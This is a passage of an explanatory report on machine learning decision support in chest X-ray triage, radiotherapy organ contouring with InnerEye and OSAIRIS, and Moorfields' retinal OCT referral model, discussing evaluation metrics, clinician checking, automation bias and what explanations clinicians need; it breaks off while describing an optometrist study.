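# Machine learning in radiology, eye care and cancer treatment decisions, and what explanations clinicians need from it

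## What these systems do in a clinic and why explanation became a problem

Machine learning is a way of building software from examples. Engineers collect thousands of scans on which doctors have marked the tumours, and a training program adjusts the software until its output matches the marks, so no one has to write rules for what a tumour looks like. Hospitals use the method mostly for work with images, in radiology, eye care and radiotherapy, and to a smaller extent for choosing cancer treatments. Nearly all of this is decision support, meaning that the software gives a clinician a finding, a score or a recommendation. The clinician makes the decision and is responsible for it, usually without being able to see why the software produced its output.

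### One patient, from X-ray to treatment

When a GP in England sends a patient for a chest X-ray because of a persistent cough, a radiologist or a specially trained radiographer will report on the image some time in the next few days. Software can sort the queue of images by urgency. *Patient and staff acceptability of an artificial intelligence software* (Steel, Duncan and colleagues, 2026) describes interviews with staff and patients in Glasgow about a product that processes an X-ray within 30 seconds and flags possible cancers for early reporting. A person still reports the X-rays, so a sorting error makes someone wait longer, either a patient whose cancer the software missed or one moved back in the queue by another patient's false alarm.

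*AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial in five English hospital trusts that switched AI sorting on or off by day for 93,326 X-rays. Sorting cut the median time to a report from 47 hours to 34. But the median wait for a CT scan was 53 days in both groups, and the median time to a lung cancer diagnosis was 44 days with sorting and 46 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The trial team thinks the likely reason is that reports did not come fast enough to change what happened next, and suggests that hospitals may have lacked the capacity to report immediately and arrange the tests that follow.

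The next job is detection, in which the radiologist reads the X-ray with the software's findings beside it. Brady, Loewe and colleagues (2025) report in *Guidelines and recommendations for radiologist staffing, education and training* that reading a plain X-ray often takes under a minute, while a complicated CT or MRI scan can take up to an hour. Missing a cancer can delay its diagnosis by months. In the English trial, the median time to diagnosis was 38 days for the 450 people with lung cancer whose X-rays both the radiologist and the software had marked abnormal. It was 177 days for the 33 whose X-rays both had passed as normal. Some of those tumours were probably invisible on an X-ray, so mistakes don't account for the whole difference.

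A false alarm does less harm than a missed finding, but false alarms are far more common. One Glasgow radiologist told Steel and colleagues about asking a colleague to recheck young people's X-rays only because the software had flagged them. Another had found several cancers that the software had missed.

A detector's sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom it flags, and its specificity is the share of people without the condition whom it does not flag. Suppose 1,000 people have an X-ray and 50 of them have a lung nodule, a small spot that may or may not be cancer. At 80% sensitivity, the software flags 40 of the 50 and misses 10. At 80% specificity, it correctly leaves 760 of the other 950 unflagged and wrongly flags 190. The radiologist gets 230 flags, of which 40, or about one in six, are correct. Most flags are false despite these fairly high percentages because most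 people have no nodule. Developers can set the software to flag at a lower score, which catches more nodules but also causes more false alarms.

These invented figures are close to real ones. Woznitza and colleagues measured a sensitivity of 79% and a specificity of 78% for nodules, but only on X-rays where the software and the radiologist's report disagreed about something, so the figures do not describe the software's overall accuracy. The two disagreed on 30% of all X-rays. Experts reviewed 26,505 of these cases and found nothing that needed action in 21,511. But 53 people with lung cancer had X-rays that the radiologist had reported as normal and the software had marked abnormal, and their median time to diagnosis was 106 days. Most disagreements need no action and a few matter a great deal, but a flag alone looks the same in both cases, so a radiologist with a minute to spend could use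 something that helps her tell them apart.

In eye care, one well-known system combines detection with sorting. Moorfields Eye Hospital in London and the company DeepMind built a model that analyzes optical coherence tomography (OCT) scans, which use light to image the layers of the retina in three dimensions. It lists likely diseases and suggests how urgently the patient needs a specialist.

Suppose the patient's CT scan and a tissue sample confirm cancer. A team of surgeons, oncologists and radiologists now meets to choose a treatment, often with only minutes for each patient. Software can also suggest treatments. IBM's Watson for Oncology, for example, took in details of a patient's case and returned a ranked list. The treating oncologist and the team have to catch any bad recommendations. If they follow one, the patient gets a weaker or more toxic treatment than she could have had, and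 they may never find out, since nobody can observe how she would have fared on the alternative. Evaluators have often relied instead on concordance, the share of cases in which a system's recommendation matches that of a group of doctors, but this doesn't show whether patients do better.

If the team chooses radiotherapy, somebody has to outline the tumour on a planning scan, along with the heart, the spinal cord and other organs that the beams should spare. This is called segmentation, or contouring among radiotherapy staff. About 40% of people with cancer in England had radiotherapy between 2013 and 2019, according to NICE's *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies to aid contouring for radiotherapy treatment planning* (2023), guidance from the body that assesses treatments and devices for the English health service. Oncologists usually draw the tumour region by hand, and radiographers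 or other planning staff may draw the organs. Software such as InnerEye, a Microsoft research project, and its successor OSAIRIS, from Cambridge University Hospitals, drafts the outlines. A consultant oncologist usually reviews the result, and clinical experts told NICE that a draft saves 10 to 30 minutes, depending on how much editing it needs.

The Royal College of Radiologists' *Guidance on auto-contouring in radiotherapy* (2024) makes whoever approves the outlines responsible for their use. The College wants hospitals to set aside time for reviewers to check each structure slice by slice in three planes. If the outline of a healthy organ is too small, the beams may damage the part outside the line. If it is too large, planners may hold back dose that the tumour needs.

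Machine-drawn outlines tend to have smooth edges and plausible shapes, which makes some errors hard to spot. The Royal College of Radiologists warns of automation bias, in which reviewers accept a machine's output without enough checking, and anchoring, in which they stay too close to the starting point they are given. For example, a doctor who begins from the software's outline may end up with a different line from the one she would have drawn on an unmarked scan.

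Outlining is much easier to check than the other tasks because the output is drawn on the scan. An oncologist can see that a line cuts through the heart without any explanation. She can partly check a nodule flag by looking at the scan again. A ranked list of drugs gives her almost nothing to look at, so the lack of an explanation is most serious there.

### How a network learns, and why its weights are not reasons

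Most current systems for medical images are neural networks. An X-ray enters the network as a grid of numbers, one for the brightness of each point. A typical unit in the first layer multiplies some of these numbers by weights, adds up the results and passes the sum on if it is above zero:

output = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

Here the x's are brightness values, the w's are the weights and b is a constant. Many units do this in parallel, and the next layer does the same with their outputs. After many layers, the network produces a number between 0 and 1, which developers use as a score for a finding such as a nodule.

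The network's weights start out random, so its first scores are useless. Engineers run a labelled X-ray through the network and measure how far the score is from the label, which is 1 for a nodule and 0 for none. For every weight, the training program calculates whether a slight increase would make that error larger or smaller, then moves the weight a tiny step in the direction that reduces the error. It repeats this over the whole collection of images, usually many times. Training for outlining works the same way, except that the training scans have a label for every voxel, the three-dimensional counterpart of a pixel. Engineers then test the network on images kept out of training. External validation is a harder test because it uses patients from places or times that did not supply the training data.

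Engineers of older systems chose which features to measure, such as roundness or the sharpness of an edge. Networks with many layers learn their features from the data instead, so nobody writes down what a nodule looks like. Baydili, Tasci and colleagues (2026) trace this change across medicine in *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*. A radiologist can dispute a rule about roundness, but she can't use the fact that one weight among several million is 0.03. That weight may affect the score of every X-ray, healthy or not, and the network's response to nodules depends on a great many weights that are also used to detect other things. An engineer could follow every multiplication, but the result would be a very long sum containing nothing a doctor could compare with what she knows about lungs.

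*What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* (Hildt, 2025) uses the researcher Jenna Burrell's distinction between three obstacles to understanding a model: companies keep their software secret, most people lack the training to read it, and the model is too complex even for trained people with access to it. A contract can deal with secrecy, and training can help people read the software, but the complexity remains in a black-box model. People cannot follow how such a model gets from input to output, even with full access to it.

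### Three questions that share one word

In this field, "explanation" often means anything a developer shows a user as the reason for a model's output or as an account of how the model works. If the software gives a patient's X-ray a score of 0.91 for a nodule, people who ask for an explanation may want quite different things.

The radiologist might ask how the model works in general, such as what tends to raise its scores and which patients it fails on. The answer is called a global explanation. *Improving Explainability and Integrability of Medical AI*, a review of research on health professionals, found six studies that stressed the importance of global explanations, including knowing when the model makes errors.

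A clinician might also ask why the model gave this score to this patient, which calls for a local explanation. For images, this is usually a heatmap, or saliency map, a coloured overlay showing which parts of the picture most affected the output. Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) point out in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* that a heatmap shows where the model was sensitive but not what it responded to there. A bright patch over the top of the right lung could equally mean that the model responded to a nodule or to an old scar. A heatmap can also look sensible but have low faithfulness, which is how closely an explanation matches what actually produced the output.

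Or she might want to know what evidence there is that scores like this one are right. That evidence consists of sensitivity and specificity in patients like hers, external validation and, best of all, a trial that measured what happened to patients. Baydili and colleagues stress that high accuracy on past records does not establish that a tool is useful in diagnosis. In the English X-ray trial, for example, quicker reports did not bring quicker diagnoses.

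A heatmap can show exactly which parts of an image influenced a score even when the score is wrong, and a model with an excellent test record can come with no explanation. Explanation and accuracy are easy to confuse, and confusing them does some harm. If a doctor asks whether the score is right and a salesman shows her a heatmap, she may mistake a picture of a plausible spot for evidence of accuracy.

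### What an explanation might be for

Hildt lists reasons writers have given for wanting explanations in medicine, including detecting bias, improving decisions, supporting informed consent and ensuring accountability. She also notes that some writers doubt explanations are needed for much of this. The disagreement is hard to settle in general because each purpose has different requirements.

The most obvious purpose of an explanation is to catch errors. *Reducing misdiagnosis in AI-driven medical diagnostics* argues that clear explanations help expose hidden mistakes by allowing a second review. If the heatmap for a flagged nodule highlights a collarbone, the radiologist can dismiss the flag. But this works only if the heatmap accurately shows what the software relied on, and only if wrong outputs tend to come with odd-looking explanations. When the software mistakes a blood vessel for a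 nodule and the heatmap highlights exactly that vessel, it gives the radiologist no warning.

A clinician also has to decide how much weight to give the output. Nicolson and colleagues distinguish trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is how far a person's decision moves towards the model's output. The aim is appropriate reliance, which means following the model when it is better than one's own judgment and not when it is worse. If clinicians rely too little on a good model, they lose its benefit. Hildt describes a network in Copenhagen that processed emergency calls and alerted dispatchers to likely cardiac arrests. It recognised more arrests than the dispatchers did, and faster, but in a randomised trial, dispatchers who received the alerts did not identify significantly more arrests than those working alone. The alerts came without reasons, which Hildt thinks may have contributed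 to this result. No study has asked the dispatchers, and the network's many false alerts could also explain it.

Patients need a different kind of explanation. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* calls for one in everyday words that tells patients what the result means for them, how sure anyone can be of it and whether it changes their choices. It also calls for keeping the software's estimate distinct from the clinician's own recommendation. Most of this depends on test results, and very little on the inside of the network.

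Responsibility for errors is less clear. Under the College's rule for radiotherapy, the person who approves the outline answers for it. *Artificial intelligence for perioperative precision in surgical oncology* says responsibility may be shared among developers, hospitals and clinicians, because an error can start in the design, the local installation, a change in the data or the way somebody used the output. An investigator working out which of these went wrong will want a log of the software version in use at least as much as a heatmap. But explanations still matter for fairness to the clinician, because it is harsh to blame a doctor for accepting an output she had no means of questioning.

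Finally, developers use explanations to improve the model. Their chief worry is the shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no medical connection to the disease. Suppose most of the cancers in a training set came from one hospital, which prints its own marker in the corner of every X-ray. A network could score well by detecting the marker, then fail at other hospitals. A heatmap highlighting that corner would reveal the problem, and developers have hours to study it, while a radiologist has seconds. Even so, Nicolson and colleagues cite work in which explanations proved ineffective at finding such false connections.

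## Outlining organs and tumours for radiotherapy: InnerEye and OSAIRIS

An oncologist can check an outline against the scan, so radiotherapy is a good setting for testing how well clinicians can work without an explanation from the software. A team at Addenbrooke's Hospital in Cambridge tested this by putting errors into the software's outlines and counting how many the doctors removed.

### Why a treatment plan needs outlines

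A radiotherapy machine sends beams through the body from many directions so that they overlap at the tumour, but every beam also passes through healthy tissue. Planning software searches for beam shapes and strengths that give the tumour its prescribed dose while keeping the dose to each nearby organ below a limit. The software can apply the spinal cord's limit only to voxels that somebody has marked as spinal cord, and it treats any part of the cord outside that outline as ordinary tissue.

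Radiotherapy staff call the healthy organs "organs at risk" and the region they want to treat the "target volume". A planning CT scan is a stack of dozens of images, and a doctor working by hand draws around each organ in every image where it appears. This takes up to three hours per patient, according to Cambridge University Hospitals' *Artificial intelligence developed by and for the NHS at Addenbrooke's reduces cancer*.

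### From scan to approved outline

Addenbrooke's built OSAIRIS from the code of InnerEye, which came from Microsoft's laboratory in Cambridge. In the InnerEye design, the planning scan goes from the scanner to the hospital's image store. A program called a gateway removes the details that identify the patient and sends the scan to a neural network on Microsoft's cloud computers. When the result comes back, the gateway restores the patient's details and sends the outlines to the hospital's systems. Microsoft's *Project InnerEye Open-Source Software for Medical Imaging AI* says that the software deletes its copies of the images immediately after using them.

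The network is a 3D U-Net, a common design for segmentation, with about 39 million adjustable numbers, according to Microsoft's *Project InnerEye evaluation shows how AI can augment and accelerate clinicians' ability*. It treats the scan as a three-dimensional block. The first half of the network shrinks the block in stages, so that later units draw on larger regions of the body and can respond to where one organ lies relative to another. The second half restores the block to full size, using fine detail kept from the earlier stages to place the edges. The network scores every voxel for each organ and for "none of these", then gives the voxel the label with the highest score.

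A cleaning step then removes stray patches far from the organ, and the software traces the edge of each labelled region to produce closed lines like those a doctor would draw. The network takes about 23 seconds to process a full scan.

The clinician opens the outlines in her usual planning software, moves any lines she disagrees with and approves the result. She still has to mark the target volumes, the areas the beams should hit. *A clinical evaluation of the performance of five commercial artificial intelligence contouring systems* describes the same division of work for most of the products tested, with the software drafting the outlines in the background.

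OSAIRIS, the tool that hospitals use, outlines organs at risk in the head and neck and the male pelvis. These typically include the brainstem, spinal cord and salivary glands in the head and neck, and the bladder, rectum and tops of the thigh bones in the pelvis. OSAIRIS does not detect tumours, although people often describe both it and InnerEye that way. The patient already has a diagnosis by the time of the planning scan.

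Some of the confusion may come from Cambridge's own descriptions of the manual work. The University of Cambridge's *OSAIRIS* describes it as selecting the area where the radiation should go, whereas the hospital describes it as drawing around healthy organs. The prostate may add to the confusion, because Microsoft's researchers mention it as a structure their experts labelled, and the whole gland is often the target in prostate cancer. But outlining the gland is a different task from finding the cancer inside it.

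### Two ways to score an outline

To test such a system, researchers compare its outline with one drawn by experts. The usual measure is the Dice score, which is based on how many voxels the two outlines share:

Dice = 2|A ∩ B| / (|A| + |B|)

Here A is the set of voxels inside the software's outline, B is the set inside the experts' outline, and the vertical bars mean "the number of voxels in". Identical outlines score 1 and outlines with no overlap score 0.

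Suppose an organ has 10,000 voxels, of which 300 form a narrow protrusion on one side. The software outlines the organ perfectly except that it leaves out the protrusion. Its outline contains 9,700 voxels, all of them correct:

Dice = 2 × 9,700 / (9,700 + 10,000) = 0.985

That looks like an excellent score, although the software has missed an entire piece of the organ. The Hausdorff distance exposes the problem because it measures the worst disagreement between the two surfaces:

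H = max( max over a of d(a, B), max over b of d(b, A) )

In this formula, A and B are the two surfaces, a and b are points on them, and d is the distance from a point to the nearest point of the other surface. The formula gives the largest such distance for any point on either surface.

Suppose each voxel is a 1 mm cube and the protrusion is 5 mm wide, 5 mm deep and 12 mm long. Its tip then lies about 12 mm from the software's outline, so the Hausdorff distance is about 12 mm. If the software had instead missed 300 voxels scattered thinly over the whole surface, the Dice score would still be 0.985, but the Hausdorff distance would be only about 1 mm. An oncologist would probably leave the scattered error alone but would have to redraw the missing protrusion.

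A single stray voxel on the far side of the body makes the Hausdorff distance enormous, even though a doctor can delete the voxel in a second. Neither measure takes account of the radiation. An error of 10 mm far from every beam may do no harm, while 2 mm can matter where the spinal cord runs beside a tumour.

### InnerEye's study and the release of its code

Microsoft's researchers had worked with the University of Cambridge and Addenbrooke's on radiotherapy for about a decade. They tried both decision trees and neural networks. Cambridge University Health Partners' *OSAIRIS* says the computer's results began to match human ones once the team moved to deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers.

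Oktay, Nanavati and colleagues (2020) published the main test of InnerEye, *Evaluation of Deep Learning to Augment Image-Guided Radiotherapy for Head and Neck*, in *JAMA Network Open*. They asked whether neural networks could outline organs accurately enough for clinical use and save time. They gathered 519 pelvic and 242 head and neck scans from eight clinical sites on several continents. Trained readers and radiation oncologists outlined 15 structures on the scans. The team trained its models on data from five sites and kept the other three for external validation.

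Experts disagree about where organs end, so the team needed to know how much disagreement was normal. Three experts outlined the same ten scans from each region, and the team gave a voxel a label if at least two of them had chosen it. For 13 of the 15 structures, Oktay and colleagues found that the software differed from the experts no more than the experts differed from each other. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, agreement was 0.98 for the left thigh bone and 0.81 for the brainstem. Bone stands out on CT, whereas the brainstem is similar in brightness to the surrounding tissue.

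The models also performed well at the three new sites. For example, the average Dice score for the left thigh bone was 98.5% on scans from the training sites and 98.0% on scans from the new ones. This is reassuring evidence that the models can handle different scanners and patients, though the thigh bone is among the easiest structures to outline. Microsoft reports that errors tended to occur at the top and bottom ends of tube-shaped structures and where two organs touch.

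An oncologist took 73 minutes on average to outline a head and neck scan by hand, and correcting the software's version took 5 minutes. The abstract originally gave 87 minutes as the manual time for prostate scans. *Error in Abstract* (2020), published in the same journal, corrects this to a trained reader's time for head and neck scans. The 93% time saving in the abstract therefore applies only to head and neck scans. Correcting the software's outline of a prostate scan took 3.4 minutes, but the corrected abstract gives no manual time for comparison.

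Microsoft released the InnerEye code in September 2020, free for anyone to use or change, with a disclaimer that it was not intended for clinical use. Hospitals that wanted to treat patients with it had to do their own testing and meet the rules for medical devices. Raj Jena, an oncologist at Addenbrooke's who had worked on InnerEye, led a team that did this testing and regulatory work with a £500,000 grant from the NHS AI Lab and scans from consenting former patients. The University of Cambridge reports that the code was well engineered but that the work on clinical risk still took more than 18 months. Staff listed everything they thought could go wrong, including poor performance on patients of unusual build.

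According to the university, Addenbrooke's has run OSAIRIS since October 2020 and uses it for around 120 patients a month. A hospital in Birmingham has used it too. Microsoft, which describes the InnerEye project as concluded, archived the code on 21 March 2024. Anyone can still copy the code, but the company no longer maintains it, so any hospital that relies on a copy has to find and fix faults itself or depend on someone else to do so.

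### What the OSAIRIS team measured

Most evaluations of outlining software report only accuracy scores. Constantinou, Hoole and colleagues (2025), in *OSAIRIS*, also measured how long clinicians spent editing, whether they liked the outlines, and whether they caught mistakes. Starting from the software's outlines saved 30.3 minutes (67%) for the head and neck and 5.4 minutes (36%) for the prostate. These figures imply that outlining by hand took about 45 and 15 minutes.

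The team then compared accuracy scores with editing times and found that the Hausdorff distance predicted editing time best, ahead of Dice. Its Spearman correlation with editing time, which compares how the two measures rank the outlines, was 0.70 (1 would mean identical rankings). Its Kendall correlation was 0.52, which means that, ignoring ties, the outline with the larger Hausdorff distance took longer to edit in about 76% of pairs. That fits the example of the missing protrusion, because a clinician spends her time fixing the places where the line is badly wrong, however well the rest of the outline overlaps. A hospital choosing between products on their Dice scores could easily pick the one that needs more editing.

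In a blinded test, clinicians rated the best human outlines no higher than the machine's. A randomised trial with a different network, *Validation of clinical acceptability of deep-learning-based automated segmentation of organs-at-risk for head-and-neck*, supports this finding. Oncologists who did not know the source of the outlines spent 0.7 hours revising the network's and 1.1 hours revising those of trained assistants.

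These results are good evidence that the outlines are usable, but weaker evidence that they are safe. Raters judge the outlines by eye, so they will miss errors that look plausible, just as they would in the clinic.

The team tested safety separately, in an exercise called "Mystery Shopping". It put deliberate errors in the outlines and checked whether they were still there after clinicians edited the outlines. Clinicians removed 81% of the errors in the prostate outlines and 72% of those in the head and neck outlines. Constantinou and colleagues also found anchoring, which seemed stronger for some structures than for others.

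### Why the press figures are so different

Microsoft's announcement of the InnerEye study said that clinicians could work up to "13 times faster". The hospital's announcement of OSAIRIS said "two and half times faster". The figures behind these claims come from different tests:

| Source | Work timed | By hand | With software | Times faster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oktay and colleagues | Head and neck organs | 73 min | 5 min | 14.7 |
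| Constantinou and colleagues | Head and neck organs | about 45 min | about 15 min | 3.0 |
| Constantinou and colleagues | Organs around the prostate | about 15 min | about 10 min | 1.6 |
| University of Cambridge | The "preparation stage" | about 90 min | about 35 min | 2.6 |

Adding the network's 23 seconds to the 5 minutes of correction in the InnerEye study lowers the ratio of manual to assisted time to 13.7, which probably explains Microsoft's figure of 13. The test used ten scans and Microsoft's own drawing software, which had tools to speed up both drawing and correction. The OSAIRIS clinicians took less time to outline by hand than those in the InnerEye study, but about three times as long to edit. Different lists of organs and different standards for an acceptable outline could explain much of the difference.

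The figure of two and a half times seems to come from the drop from 90 minutes to 35. That saves 55 minutes, well above the 30 minutes saved in the formal evaluation, so the "preparation stage" may include work besides outlining organs. Cambridge Enterprise's *An AI tool to reduce image segmentation*, a page aimed at companies that might license OSAIRIS, advertises a drop from hours to one or two minutes. This must be the computer's processing time alone, since it leaves no time for a doctor to check the outlines.

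Results from other systems are closer to the OSAIRIS evaluation than to the InnerEye study. *Time efficiency, geometric accuracy, and clinical impact of AI-assisted contouring of organs* reports that contouring by hand took 55 minutes, while reviewing and correcting the AI's contours took 17. The time saving falls to 51% once file processing and import are included. The paper notes that an earlier evaluation of the same company's software claimed a saving of up to 95%, and suggests that the difference is due to the choice of organs, notably the omission of the larynx. *AI-Based Dose Compliance of Secondary Organs at Risk in Head and Neck Cancer Radiotherapy* found a 56% time saving on ten organs.

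Minutes saved are more useful to a hospital than ratios. With 120 patients a month, OSAIRIS would save clinicians about 11 hours a month if all the patients had prostate cancer and about 61 hours if all had head and neck cancer. The hospital says patients also start treatment sooner, but measurements of editing time can't show whether they do.

### How far checking by eye can replace an explanation

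A visible outline removes most of the need for a local explanation. An oncologist who spots a wrong line can move it. She gains nothing from learning which voxels caused the error, and the reasons matter even less when the line is right.

But clinicians missed about a quarter of the planted errors, even with the scan in front of them. How much this matters depends on how often the software makes serious errors, which a test with planted errors can't measure. Suppose it gets one head and neck outline in 100 badly wrong, and each patient has 15 outlines. If clinicians catch 72% of the errors, about one patient in 24 would be treated on a plan with a serious error. At one bad outline in 1,000, it would be about one patient in 240. The network's own errors may also be easier or harder to spot than those the testers made.

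Many outlining errors that get past the oncologist's check probably do little harm. *Inverse treatment planning using deep learning-based organs at risk in radiotherapy* describes a small study in which planners used a network's uncorrected organ outlines, and the doses to the tumour and organs changed only slightly. Its conclusion is suitably cautious, recommending a larger study. A small study is also unlikely to include the rare bad outline that the oncologist's check is meant to catch.

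Anchoring is the more awkward problem, because it means the physician's check is not independent of the outline being checked. *Do AI-based contouring algorithms influence physicians in the online adaptive radiotherapy* (2026), a study of bladder cancer treatment, shows how strong the effect can be. Thirteen physicians corrected outlines of the treatment target from three algorithms of differing quality, in cases chosen because parts of the target had moved by more than 5 mm. In 151 of 169 comparisons, the worse starting outline led to the worse final one. On average, the physicians removed only 16% to 50% of the error. They were plainly adjusting the outlines they had been given instead of drawing the correct ones. The effect is likely to be weaker with OSAIRIS, because most organs are easier to see than treatment targets.

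The same pull can also make outlines more consistent. In the study that found a 51% time saving, outlines varied less between clinicians when they started from the software's draft, which the researchers attribute to the consistent starting point. This helps when the draft is good, but a bad draft pulls every clinician's outline towards the same error.

An explanation would do little about these problems. A clinician who overlooks a misplaced line on the scan may well overlook a heatmap beside it, and the heatmap gives her more to look at in the same few minutes. It would be more useful to mark the places where the network's scores for two labels were nearly equal, so that she could look there first, though this would still miss errors where the network gave the wrong label a high score. She could avoid anchoring altogether by drawing each organ before seeing the draft, but then the software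 would save her no time.

Scans also don't always show where an organ ends. The brainstem continues into the spinal cord without a visible border, so clinicians follow a convention about where to divide them. InnerEye's errors clustered at ends like these. There, the oncologist needs to know which convention the people who labelled the training scans followed. This is a fact about how the model works in general, so the manual could state it in a sentence.

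Checking may also get weaker with time. In *Auditing the clinical usage of deep-learning based organ-at-risk auto-segmentation in radiotherapy*, Mason, Doherty and colleagues (2025) tracked how staff at one institution edited outlines for 1,255 patients in the 18 months after it introduced such software. The surface Dice score, which measures how closely the surfaces of two outlines match, rose from an initial 0.87. If the score compares the software's draft with the approved outline, staff were changing less. The software may have improved, or staff may have learned which small edits were pointless, but they could equally have been checking less carefully. HospiMedica's *Radiotherapy Professionals Embrace AI as a Clinical Support Tool* (2026) reports that staff at five English centres were overwhelmingly positive about such drafts, but that some clinicians worry their skills will erode.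 If that happens, people who rarely outline an organ themselves will also get worse at noticing when an outline is wrong.

Hospitals can at least watch for this by recording how much each person edits. Doolan's conference poster, *Detecting Automation Bias*, compared how much four radiotherapy staff corrected the software's outlines with how much correction the outlines had needed when the hospital first tested the software. Three of the four were correcting less. After Doolan presented the findings, one of those three began to edit far more, and the average surface score for agreement between draft and final outline fell from 0.95 to 0.66 in ten days. This is one person over a short period, and more editing doesn't always improve an outline.

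## Reading retinal scans: the Moorfields model and diabetic eye screening

The model from Moorfields Eye Hospital and DeepMind splits the work between two neural networks. The first outlines the tissues in an eye scan, and the second uses those outlines to suggest diagnoses and a referral. Clinicians can check the outlines against the scan, which helps them catch some errors, but they cannot see from the scan whether the referral is wrong. In its first test, the model did as well as the hospital's best specialists. Seven years later it was still not in routine use, although hospitals and clinics had already adopted simpler software for diabetic eye disease.

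### What the eye clinic has to decide

An OCT machine works rather like ultrasound, but it measures reflected near-infrared light instead of sound. Each scan at Moorfields has 128 slices and covers a block of tissue 6 mm wide, 6 mm long and 2.3 mm deep around the macula, the central part of the retina that provides sharp colour vision. The hospital performs more than 5,000 scans a week, according to *Google DeepMind*, its question-and-answer page for patients.

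The most urgent finding is new blood vessels growing into the retina from the layer beneath it. They can leak and quickly destroy central vision, most often in the "wet" form of age-related macular degeneration. Experts recommend treatment within two weeks of the first symptoms, but Moorfields says hospitals often miss this target because they receive too many referrals.

The hospital sorts patients into four groups. New blood vessels make a referral urgent, and swelling caused by diabetes or a blocked vein makes it semi-urgent. Most other macular diseases lead to a routine referral, and a patient with none of these needs observation only. If a patient has several diseases, the hospital uses the group for the most urgent one.

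### From scan to tissue map to referral

*Clinically applicable deep learning for diagnosis and referral in retinal disease* (De Fauw, Ledsam and colleagues, 2018) describes how the model makes this decision. The first network is a 3D U-Net, the same design that InnerEye uses, and it gives every voxel one of 15 labels. Some labels mark normal anatomy, others mark signs of disease, such as fluid inside the retina, and three mark faults in the scan, such as the gap a blink leaves. The result is a coloured map of the tissues.

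Eye doctors labelled about three slices in each of 877 scans to train this network. That took about as much work as labelling 21 scans in full, and it let the team include a much wider range of patients and diseases.

Parts of many scans are ambiguous even to a specialist, so the team trained the first network five times, each time with different random starting weights and the scans in a different order. The five copies produce maps that match where the scan is clear and may differ where it is ambiguous.

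The second network takes only these maps as input, at a coarser resolution of 43 slices. To train it, the team ran 14,884 scans from 7,621 patients through the first network and paired the maps with diagnoses and referral decisions. These labels came from a search of the hospital's notes and a review of the scans by ophthalmologists and optometrists. The network scores each of the four referral groups and ten other labels, such as "normal" and "macular hole". Five copies of the network score each of the five maps, and the model averages the 25 results.

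The team then adjusted the scores. For a yes-or-no diagnosis, it used this formula:

p = aq / (aq + (1 − a)(1 − q))

Here q is the averaged score, p is the adjusted score and a is a number between 0 and 1. The team chose a so that a cut-off of 50% gave the best average of sensitivity and specificity on a separate set of scans. If a is 0.5, the score stays the same. If a is 0.8, a score of 30% becomes 63%, so the model reports the disease as present. A clinician who reads "63%" as the patient's chance of having the disease could be badly wrong, because the figure depends partly on how the developers balanced missed cases against false alarms.

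### The test on 997 patients

De Fauw and colleagues tested the model on scans from 997 patients kept out of training. They used each patient's later records to determine the final diagnosis and the referral that would have been best. About a quarter of the patients belonged in each referral group.

The model assigned 55 patients to the wrong group, an error rate of 5.5%. Four retina specialists and four optometrists from Moorfields also judged the same scans. Using only the scan, the two best specialists had error rates of 6.7% and 6.8%, not significantly different from the model's. The other six experts did significantly worse.

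In a second session, the experts also saw a photograph of the retina and a summary of the patient's notes, as they would in a real clinic, while the model still had only the scan. Five of the eight experts now performed about as well as the model, and three remained significantly worse. The model did not put any patient who needed an urgent referral into the observation group.

These results are strong for a hard task, on which the eight experts agreed unanimously in only 63.5% of cases even with all the information. But Moorfields supplied the training scans, the test scans, the experts and the referral rules, so this was not external validation. The team also excluded diseases with fewer than ten cases, scans too poor to read and scans it couldn't assign a diagnosis to, although high-street optometrists can't exclude such patients.

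### What happened on other scanners

All the training scans came from one type of scanner, the Topcon 3D OCT. When the team tried the model on 116 patients scanned with a Heidelberg Spectralis, it got almost half the referrals wrong. Spectralis images have higher contrast, and the first network labelled some of the sharper structures as extra layers of retina.

The team labelled slices from 152 Spectralis scans, retrained the first network on both types of scan and left the second network unchanged. It also ran a smaller trial with 61 scans from a third make of scanner, the Zeiss Cirrus.

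| Scanner | Patients or scans tested | Errors before retraining | Labelled scans added | Errors after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topcon 3D OCT | 997 | 5.5% | none | not applicable |
| Heidelberg Spectralis | 116 | 46.6% | 152 | 3.4% |
| Zeiss Cirrus | 61 | 16.4% | 6 | 9.8% |

The best technical argument for the two-stage design is that the team could reuse everything the second network had learned from nearly 15,000 cases, because a new scanner changes how fluid looks in the image but not what it means for the patient. The 3.4% error rate represents only four patients, so the true rate could easily be twice as high. Five specialists who also had notes and photographs got between 1.7% and 3.4% of the same cases wrong.

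Before retraining, the five maps differed widely from one another on Spectralis scans, so a clinician who looked at them would have had good reason to ignore the referral.

### What a clinician can check on the tissue map

The tissue map is more dependable than a heatmap because the second network receives no other information about the eye. If none of the five maps shows fluid, fluid can't be the reason for an urgent referral.

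Clinicians can also check the map, much as oncologists check InnerEye's outlines. An optometrist can scroll through the slices, compare the colours with the scan and notice if the software has labelled a shadow as fluid. The team's viewer shows the thickness and volume of each tissue, and the user can switch between the five maps to see where they disagree. De Fauw and colleagues give the example of a poor image that produced an obviously wrong map, so a clinician could discard the referral.

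But the second network is still a black box. Suppose the map shows a small pocket of fluid and a slight bulge in the layer beneath the retina, and the model recommends an urgent referral. The optometrist can't tell whether the fluid, the bulge or both led to that recommendation. If she agrees with the whole map but thinks the case is routine, she has nothing further to examine. The 2018 announcement in Moorfields Eye Hospital's *DeepMind Updates* (2019) says that the system provides information to help explain how it arrives at its recommendations, which is fair for the first network but overstates how much the second explains.

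De Fauw and colleagues also trained a network to go straight from the scan to the referral, without the map, and its error rate was the same, 5.5%. The map therefore neither improved nor reduced accuracy, although people often assume that a model must lose some accuracy to become easier to understand. Apart from making the model easier to adapt to new scanners, the map is useful only if clinicians make better decisions when they can see it.

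### Optometrists who saw the map did worse

In *Diagnostic decisions of specialist optometrists exposed to ambiguous deep-learning outputs*, Carmichael, Costanza and colleagues (2024), a team from University College London and Moorfields, tested this on 30 of the hospital's optometrists. They gave each optometrist 30 cases from the 2018 study, ten with no help from the model, ten with its diagnosis, and ten with both the diagnosis and the tissue map. They matched the three sets for disease and difficulty, and deliberately included many cases in which the model had been wrong or had given high scores to more than one diagnosis.

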